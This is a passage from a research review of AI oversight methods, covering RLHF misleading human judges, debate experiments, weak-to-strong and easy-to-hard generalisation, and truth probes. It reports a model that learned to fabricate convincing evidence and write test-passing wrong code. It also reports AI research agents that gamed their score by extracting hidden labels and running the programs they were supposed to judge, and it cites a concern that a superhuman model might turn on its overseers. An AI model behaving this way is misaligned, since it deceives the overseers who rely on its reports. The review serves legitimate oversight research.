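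The trained story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a judge wrote. In one example, a wrong program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the program that replaced it after training passed only 26.8%. The judge's own tests exposed the first program but not the second.

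In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems. Training had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for about 87% of the questions. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but never the story. When they repeated the training with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judging. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, because training cut short roughly a third of the task descriptions.

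The false-positive rates still describe how those people judged those answers, but the critique affects what the rates imply about ordinary RLHF. Without access to the story, a model can't learn to answer correctly and a reward model can't reward correct answers, so training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded. The experiment fairly represents training on D* in using a reward model that can't recognise a correct answer. But it is weak evidence about human simulators that can work out the right answer, because the story model usually couldn't.

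### Checks that miss the defect

A reviewer can be active and attentive without making the check that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent, a model that writes and edits code on its own. Each person had six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first three tasks, participants saw how they had done.

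Participants caught and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

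In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
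| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most failures came early. In 23 attempts, people did only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. The second round went better because people aimed their checks better and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often.

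A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant, but only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

People can reach the right verdict on a piece of work without finding what is wrong with it. For example, an engineer might reject a faulty change because of a harmless line and miss the bug. Most tests of oversight methods score only verdicts, so they would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the confirmation-bias study, provides material for a stricter test. The researchers assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with experts' notes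 on where the flawed ones go wrong. So far they have used these to test AI models rather than people, scoring separately whether a model's verdict was right and whether it named the actual error. One set contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason.

### Where help worked

People judge better with some kinds of help. One of the larger gains comes from a debate experiment in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued about a short story that they could read and the judge could not. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which covers research on persuasion by language models, people were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% without one. Much of this gain may come from information in the story that the debaters had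 and the judges lacked.

Having an opponent also seems to affect a judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that a model acting as judge became more accurate when they made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a single adviser more persuasive. RLHF without an opponent resembles the single-adviser case.

The effect is smaller when people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the truth, 75% of judges who had started out wrong changed their minds, but when it argued for a wrong answer, so did 51% of those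 who had started out right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so a reward model trained on such judgements would learn from many wrong labels.

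Voting helped more in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where the accuracy of a weighted vote among several judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after debate. Weighting votes by confidence also raised accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. These results are relevant to AISI's question of whether to give confident raters more weight. The coding study suggests a limit to that approach, because people who missed a defect were nearly as confident as people who fixed one.

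Experiments on doctors show less benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without one, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial that found a modest gain, and other work suggesting that doctors benefit more if they are trained to use AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

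Most of these results fit a pattern found in a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues cite. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. We would expect this if people can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If a model gets 75% of two-option questions right and someone overrides a random tenth of its answers, the score falls to 70%. To do better, people need something they can check for themselves, such as a quotation or an opponent's specific objection.

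Debate's advantage over a single adviser doesn't show that it would improve on simply accepting a model's answers. In the debate experiments, the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so people who trusted it did badly. A company would normally ask its model for its best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method with human judges beat a strong model used in that way.

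### From known answers to unknown ones

In all these experiments, somebody knew the answer. For example, a method that helps novices match doctors has been tested only against mistakes that doctors recognise. If the doctors share a misconception, agreement with that misconception will count as success.

Cotra considered what to do once a model is better than every human expert at a task, starting from the assumption that methods which had worked in several sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of continuing to work. That is plausible, but it is also an inference from D to D*, about the supervision method rather than the model. Researchers can partly test it by checking whether the method's benefit shrinks as they use harder questions and stronger models, while they still know the answers. Recchia and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

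The judges also differ from the people who would supervise an advanced system. Most were non-experts, as in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, and many had only a few minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post proposed creating novices by giving capable people too little time. A short time limit simulates work that is too long to check, but not work that nobody understands, and a company could give its engineers more than ten minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test how more skilled judges would do. Some participants in the coding study said they had checked less because nothing was at stake, so professionals might catch more. But the tasks in that study were single functions, and a defect would be much harder to find in a twenty-thousand-line change.

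The models were also weak by current standards. Bowman and colleagues used a 2022 model, Wen and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, and Recchia and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Experts could still mark all the models' answers.

Many of the errors were also artificial, because researchers had planted a defect or told a model to defend a falsehood. Results from Wen and colleagues suggest that such errors may not be a good substitute for natural ones. They tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had separated good programs from bad almost perfectly in a model trained to insert flaws, but it did no better than chance on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

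## Experiments that train on weak labels or easy cases and test on hard ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and mostly measure the judges rather than the model. To study whether a model trained on flawed judgements will copy the flaws, researchers can replace the human judges with a second model. As in sandwiching, they choose questions with known answers and hide those answers during training.

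The software company can train a model on its engineers' verdicts on long changes, which are the cases it wants to train for, but some of those verdicts are wrong. It can also train on their verdicts on short changes, which are correct but cover only easier cases. In weak-to-strong experiments, which imitate the first option, researchers train a model on flawed labels and test it on the same sort of cases. In easy-to-hard experiments, which imitate the second, they train a model on correct labels for easy cases and test it on hard ones. A model could succeed at one and fail at the other, because weak-to-strong training requires it to disregard errors in its labels, while easy-to-hard training requires it to extrapolate to harder cases than the labels cover.

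### A small model in the engineers' place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the weak-to-strong design at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, where it made mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and called its performance the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student rises from its supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

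PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) includes an example with photographs. AlexNet, an old image classifier, identified 54.90% of them correctly. A stronger network trained on AlexNet's labels reached 66.83%, and the same network trained on correct labels reached 74.49%. The PGR is therefore (66.83 − 54.90) / (74.49 − 54.90), or about 0.61.

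PGR can be misleading when the gap is very small or very large. In one of Jeon and colleagues' tests on product reviews, the student gained only half a point, from 69.74% to 70.23%, but the PGR was 31% because the ceiling was just 71.33%. In a test on wildlife photographs, the student gained three points, but the PGR was below 6% because the ceiling was almost 95%.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They turned 22 language tasks into yes-or-no questions, and also tried chess puzzles and the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

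| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even for the widest gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% for small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
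| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training on the conversations first, without the preference labels: 10 to 20 points more |

The preference data come closest to what developers do in RLHF, and they gave the worst results. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the confidence method still didn't work on these data. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

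The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. Suppose the weak supervisor labels a code change as safe, but the student assigns a 95% probability to its containing a bug. Ordinary training moves the student's prediction towards "safe", and the extra term counteracts this. This helps only if the student's predictions are better than its supervisor's. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

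### Which errors the student copies

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students partly imitate their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct labels. The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic had the same problem.

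Agreement between student and supervisor also shows how much the student copied. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70. A student that keeps 66 of the 70 right answers and corrects 12 of the 30 wrong ones is right on 78 questions, but it agrees with its supervisor on 84 because it also repeats 18 mistakes. With plain training, Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence method reduced agreement, mostly because students repeated fewer mistakes.

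Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although all of them were trained to match its labels. Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold for human supervisors. Pre-training teaches a large model what people say and believe, but not what a small model will get wrong, so a human judge's mistakes may be much easier to copy, a difference they called "imitation saliency". The experiment may therefore underestimate how common human simulators would be in practice.

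Burns and colleagues also listed "pretraining leakage". The student has probably read human discussions of many of the test questions, or of similar ones, so training on weak labels may only have to bring out what it has already read. Knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what a model might know about a twenty-thousand-line change, could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, they had AlexNet supervise an image model whose pre-training had included no classification labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen the answers.

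The difference between random and systematic error explains part of these results. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a model that learns the general pattern will be more accurate than its labels. But it can learn a systematic omission as easily as any other pattern. In initial tests with several types of artificial error, Burns and colleagues found that student models did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

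Theorists have since found other ways for a student to outperform its supervisor. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for simple models that a student can correct for a supervisor that has fitted its own training data too closely. They also showed that a student can learn the easy features of a task from its supervisor and draw the difficult ones from its own pre-training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty on fitting the labels too closely) and early stopping among the existing explanations, and notes that each gives the student an advantage its supervisor lacks.

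*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains this by complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and finish at 75% if each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong. On this account, the company's model could correct its engineers on bugs that it already recognises and they don't, but training would not help with bugs that both miss.

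A better average can also hide a dangerous kind of mistake. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the supervisor is uncertain and the student is confidently wrong. Of the quantities it examines, the variance of the student's predictions was most strongly associated with these errors, and the paper proposes using it as an early warning. Without such a warning, an engineer who has doubts about a long code change might drop them because the model seems confident.

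### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on correct labels for cases from the same pool as those it later labelled, which made its job easier than the engineers' in one important respect. The engineers learned their trade on changes they could understand, and nobody has shown them the right answers for a large set of twenty-thousand-line changes.

Jeon and colleagues removed this advantage. They trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones, then trained the stronger network on those labels. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than AlexNet. They also tested three shifts that occur naturally, with the following accuracies:

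| Test | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from other camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The average PGR was 1.8%, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. The high ceilings show that the student could have learned the tasks, so the low PGR was due to the supervision.

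The damage was smaller on text. When the supervisor labelled reviews by people it hadn't seen, the PGR for plain training ranged from 11% to 50%. On preferences between chatbot replies, it was about 22% with a shift and 23% without one. But Jeon and colleagues used more training examples in these shifted tests than in the unshifted ones, which probably made the shift look less harmful than it was.

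Their remedy, RAVEN, trains the student on several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. It starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then uses the full set and adjusts the weights as the student improves. With three supervisors, the average PGR on the three image tests rose from 1.8% to 16.1%. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, although it was given no correct labels. The company could use something similar to find out which engineers to trust on unfamiliar changes. But because RAVEN starts with the examples on which supervisors agree, if all the engineers overlook the same bug, the model will start by learning to overlook it too. In the main experiments the supervisors differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that this may not capture how much human experts differ.

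The data can also shift after training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied reward models that learned from weak preference labels and appeared to succeed on data like their training data, but failed to transfer to other preference datasets. The paper presents evidence that training on weak labels can make a model rely more on features particular to its training data and less on the more general features it already had.

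### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to automate research on weak-to-strong training with AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a supervisor model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and share its findings on a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and returned only the performance gap recovered (PGR).

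Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did best when the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without different starting points, they soon converged on similar ideas.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method, when transferred to new tasks, scored 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematical problems and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explained that this method relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

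One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, uses the student's own predictions to correct the supervisor's labels. It prompts the untrained student several times to compare two replies, varying the wording and the order of the replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor is right on similar examples, and combines that estimate with the student's prediction by Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor's label favours reply A and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on similar examples, while the student's prediction gives A a 20% chance of being better. The odds for A are then (0.2/0.8) × (0.6/0.4), or 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%, so the student trains on a label that favours B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 69%, and the label would favour A. The method repeats the calculation twice with the newly trained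 student's predictions.

The researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the result by half a point, which could be chance. They thought the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspected that their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple. They tried only one method, so the result doesn't show that the others would fail at that scale, but none has yet worked there.

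The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem, having noticed that it was usually correct. In the code task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but had predicted none of these tricks. They had also allowed unlimited submissions, so the agents could keep whatever happened to score well on the test set. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

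The comparison with the humans slightly favours the agents, who could invent new methods and started from the two researchers' code, while the researchers were tuning existing methods. The gap is still far too large for this to explain. A bigger limitation is that the agents needed a score, which the server could compute only because it held the correct labels. The company's long changes have no such labels, so no server could compute a PGR for them. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and hopes that a method that works across many fields could later help train models to judge fuzzier work.

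### Correct answers to easier problems

In easy-to-hard experiments, the training labels are correct but the test cases are harder than the training cases. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They gave the models solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They expected checking to carry over to harder problems better than solving does, so they trained reward models on the easy solutions, some to judge each step and some to judge the final answer. The reward models then scored attempts at problems of every level.

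Sun and colleagues used these scores in two ways. First, they had a model with 34 billion parameters write 1,024 solutions to each problem, then chose an answer by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. This method solved 52.5% of MATH500, a test of 500 problems from all five levels. A plain majority vote among 256 solutions from a model of the same size, also trained only on the easy solutions, solved at most 46.0%. Second, they used the scores in reinforcement learning to train a model with seven billion parameters, which then solved 34.0% at the first attempt. An earlier model trained on all five levels had solved 33.0%.

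The 34.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines easy and hard problems:

| Seven-billion-parameter model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The gain on the hard levels was 1.1 points, or about three more problems solved. Sun and colleagues also reached 34.0% with another algorithm that trained on easy questions alone. When they added the hard questions, using only the reward model to reward answers to them, accuracy on the hard levels fell to 10.7%, below where it had started. The voting results support their claim better, since weighted voting had a larger advantage over plain voting on harder problems. They found a similar benefit in programming, where a reward model trained on introductory problems helped choose among solutions to interview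 questions. On competition problems, though, the larger model still solved only 3% completely.

In mathematics, checking may transfer well from easy problems to hard ones, because hard problems often have more steps but each step is no harder to check. Checking can transfer less well to long code changes, because a checker trained on short changes would not have been trained to look for conflicts between distant parts of a program.

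Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported more striking results. They asked how much of the benefit of training on hard examples a model gets from easy ones:

(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions on a college-level test correctly before training, 60% after training on college questions, and 58% after training on school questions. Training on school questions has then given 80% of the benefit of training on college questions. Across four sets of questions and open models of up to about 70 billion parameters, training on easy questions usually gave between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. The experiments used seven definitions of difficulty, six of them based on human measures, such as the school grade a question was meant for.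 According to a post by the Allen Institute for AI, ten high-school examples helped models answer college science questions as much as ten college examples did, regardless of model size.

The model must have learned college physics in pre-training, because ten examples are too few to teach it. The examples presumably showed it that the task was to give correct answers. Hase and colleagues suggested that models may represent whether a statement is true in a way that doesn't depend on its difficulty. If so, correct labels on short changes might be enough to train the software company's model to use that representation when it reports on long ones. They also pointed out that hard examples cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes, so a developer may get better results on hard questions by collecting easy examples instead.

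Pretraining leakage is a problem here too, because college exam questions and answers are common on the web and a model can answer many of them from memory rather than by extrapolating. Hase and colleagues also noticed that performance may decline once the difficulty gap is large enough.

### Wider gaps and other measures of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this with wider gaps and came to a much less hopeful conclusion. They measured difficulty by the records of thousands of language models on six benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the probability of a correct answer is

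P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This is the formula that reward models use, with ability and difficulty in place of the scores of two answers. Kordi and colleagues fitted both quantities to the models' records and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine, and repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

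Training helped most on groups of questions about as hard as those used for training. On a benchmark of university-level questions, training on the easiest group helped with other easy groups, but the benefit soon disappeared on the harder half. As the gap in difficulty grew, accuracy sometimes fell below the model's accuracy without extra training. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

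Kordi and colleagues compared their scores of difficulty for models with school grade, length and the number of reasoning steps, which are meant to reflect difficulty for people. Most of the correlations were weak or negative, and the highest was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics. The researchers argued that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalisation because a set of questions that people find hard includes many that models find easy.

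This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared easy training with no further training. Kordi and colleagues' models had already been through instruction training, which may have left little knowledge for further examples to draw out. On one set of school science questions, training on any one difficulty group made almost no difference to results on the others, even neighbouring groups, so the gap in difficulty cannot have been the cause there. The hardest group also contains the questions that nearly all models get wrong, some of which may have mistaken official answers.

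The low correlation also matters to the company because some of the cases in D*, which people can't check, may be easy for a model. A model might, for example, trace a value through twenty thousand lines without much trouble. The results of Hase and colleagues would be the better guide to such cases, while the results of Kordi and colleagues would be the better guide to long changes that are difficult for the model as well.

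Other comparisons disagree as well. Of the five earlier studies that Kordi and colleagues list, two favour easy training data, two favour hard data, and one finds that models do best when training and test questions are equally difficult. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided problems into five difficulty levels and used reinforcement learning to train a separate model on each. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better than the others at every level. A developer facing D* doesn't have correct labels for the hardest cases, so if this result is general, their model will perform worse than it would with those labels, even when easy-to-hard training works.

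The transfer of checking, on which Sun and colleagues relied, can also fail. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2026) found that reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution gave unreliable scores when applied to the output of reasoning models, which write long passages of trial and self-correction before they answer. In one such reward model, 80% of the features that the researchers analysed responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, rather than to mathematics. A reward model like that may judge solutions accurately when they are laid out like its training examples, so a test on similar solutions would not expose the problem.

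### The same questions with a different tag

Training on one set of cases can ruin performance on another even when both are equally difficult. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues showed this with school science questions in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026). They put the tag "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question. The questions were the same under both tags.

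The researchers first built a model with two characters. Alice answers correctly when the tag is A and refuses when it is B. Bob does the opposite. They wrote both characters' answers to 375 questions under each tag and trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on these 1,500 examples. It learned to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the tag. Its accuracy was 0.40 under both tags.

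Barzdukas and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions with tag B fell from 0.40 to 0. When they trained on tag B instead, the opposite happened.

The result occurs because Alice's answers earn reward on tag A and Bob's refusals never do, so training makes Alice more likely until she gives every answer. Alice also refuses on tag B, and training never penalised this because it never included that tag. The researchers proved that in an idealised mixture of fixed characters, this process always leaves only the characters that earn the most reward in training, however they behave elsewhere. The model could still answer, since both characters had that ability, but it had not gained much, because the original Gemma model scored 65.1% before the experiment.

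Barzdukas and colleagues built the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that a model's score can rise on one set of cases while it fails completely on another. It gives no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training, and the researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like it. They got similar results with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and with two different sets of questions in place of tags.

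In another version, the tags were years. The researchers built a model with three characters, each of which answered questions tagged up to its cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first, the 2024 character gave most of the answers. After reinforcement learning on questions tagged 2025, the 2025 character gave most of them, and after another round on questions tagged 2026, the 2026 character did. Accuracy on questions tagged 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who regularly retrains on recent cases could therefore fix each failure and still see it recur the next year.

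For the software company, the length of a change could act as the tag. A model can easily distinguish fifty lines from twenty thousand, and it might be careful only with the short changes. The results from Hase and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues don't rule this out, because they show what particular models did on particular questions, and another model could have learned something else from the same labels.

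### Somebody always had the answers

Both designs rely on correct answers that the researchers hide from the model. Researchers need these answers to compute a PGR or to measure how a model did on level 5 mathematics. They can also use them to choose a method or a model before the final test. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Sun and colleagues used 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide which version of each model to keep after reinforcement learning, so the answers to hard problems affected the outcome even though no model trained on them. A company working on D* would have to choose its method and decide when to stop training without such answers.

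These experiments also use "hard" to mean hard for a small language model, an old image classifier or a school pupil, rather than too hard for experts to check. A mathematician can check every solution in MATH500, and a teacher can mark the college science questions. Kordi and colleagues, who defined difficulty without using human judgements, cautioned that their conclusions may not extend to fields where reliable labels are hard to obtain. The experiments show that a model can be right where its supervisor was wrong, or can answer questions harder than any it trained on. They provide little evidence about questions that no expert has been able to answer, or about supervisors who are all wrong in the same way.

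Researchers could make the supervisors more realistic. Burns and colleagues proposed having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models on questions adults can answer, to see whether the results with small models as supervisors hold up. The strongest models' training data includes a great deal about what children believe, so the test would show whether these models copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes.

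Leike worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 experiments. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he called using weak-to-strong training on tasks nobody can evaluate a "leap of faith on generalization" and said he was not a fan of taking it. He added that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking this leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to use the method as a check. A developer could train its main model with human judges and AI assistance, then have a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods evaluate the result. If the two methods disagree about a long code change, the developer at least knows where to look. If they agree, they may still share a mistake, so the check is more useful when the methods have less in common.

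## Experiments that draw answers from a model with no labels

Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard training both need labels. The software company could instead try to draw out an answer that the model already has, without using labels. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. Its appeal is that the model can't learn to copy mistakes in the engineers' labels.

The approach assumes that a language model represents whether a statement is true, because this helps it predict text. For example, an author who has been right so far will probably be right in the next sentence too. The approach also assumes that truth has a structure few other features share. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a developer could search the model for a feature that behaves this way, without knowing any of the right answers.

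### A statement and its negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a truth probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a text is true from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing the text. CCS does not change the network.

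The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the network's activations at the end of each version. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word. To remove its effect, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The main remaining difference should then be that one version is true and the other false.

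The probe gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 50% would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. It is 0.25 when both are 0.5 and 1.45 when both are 0.9.

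A probe that is wrong about everything has the same loss as one that is right about everything, so the method doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which uses a little information from the correct labels.

On ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly. A probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and using labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. The accuracy of one model's direct answers then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual format may have caused the fall, since a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The result therefore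 doesn't establish that CCS found knowledge the model had stopped expressing.

### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Suppose the company asks whether each of four changes is safe:

| Change | Is it safe? | Would an engineer call it safe? | Does it edit the payment code? |
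|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

A probe could follow any of the three columns by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 where the column has "Yes", and doing the reverse where it has "No". The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is exactly zero for all three probes. This works even for the payment code, which has nothing to do with safety, because a probe can test whether the stated answer matches that column, and the result flips whenever the answer flips. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of the questions.

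The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. What training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added some through the prompts. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for every unsupervised method they tried. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

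In a more realistic version, the prompt included a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to give Alice's opinion. The researchers acknowledged that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. In a third experiment, the prompt showed that Alice answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies but remained accurate about other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly avoided this error.

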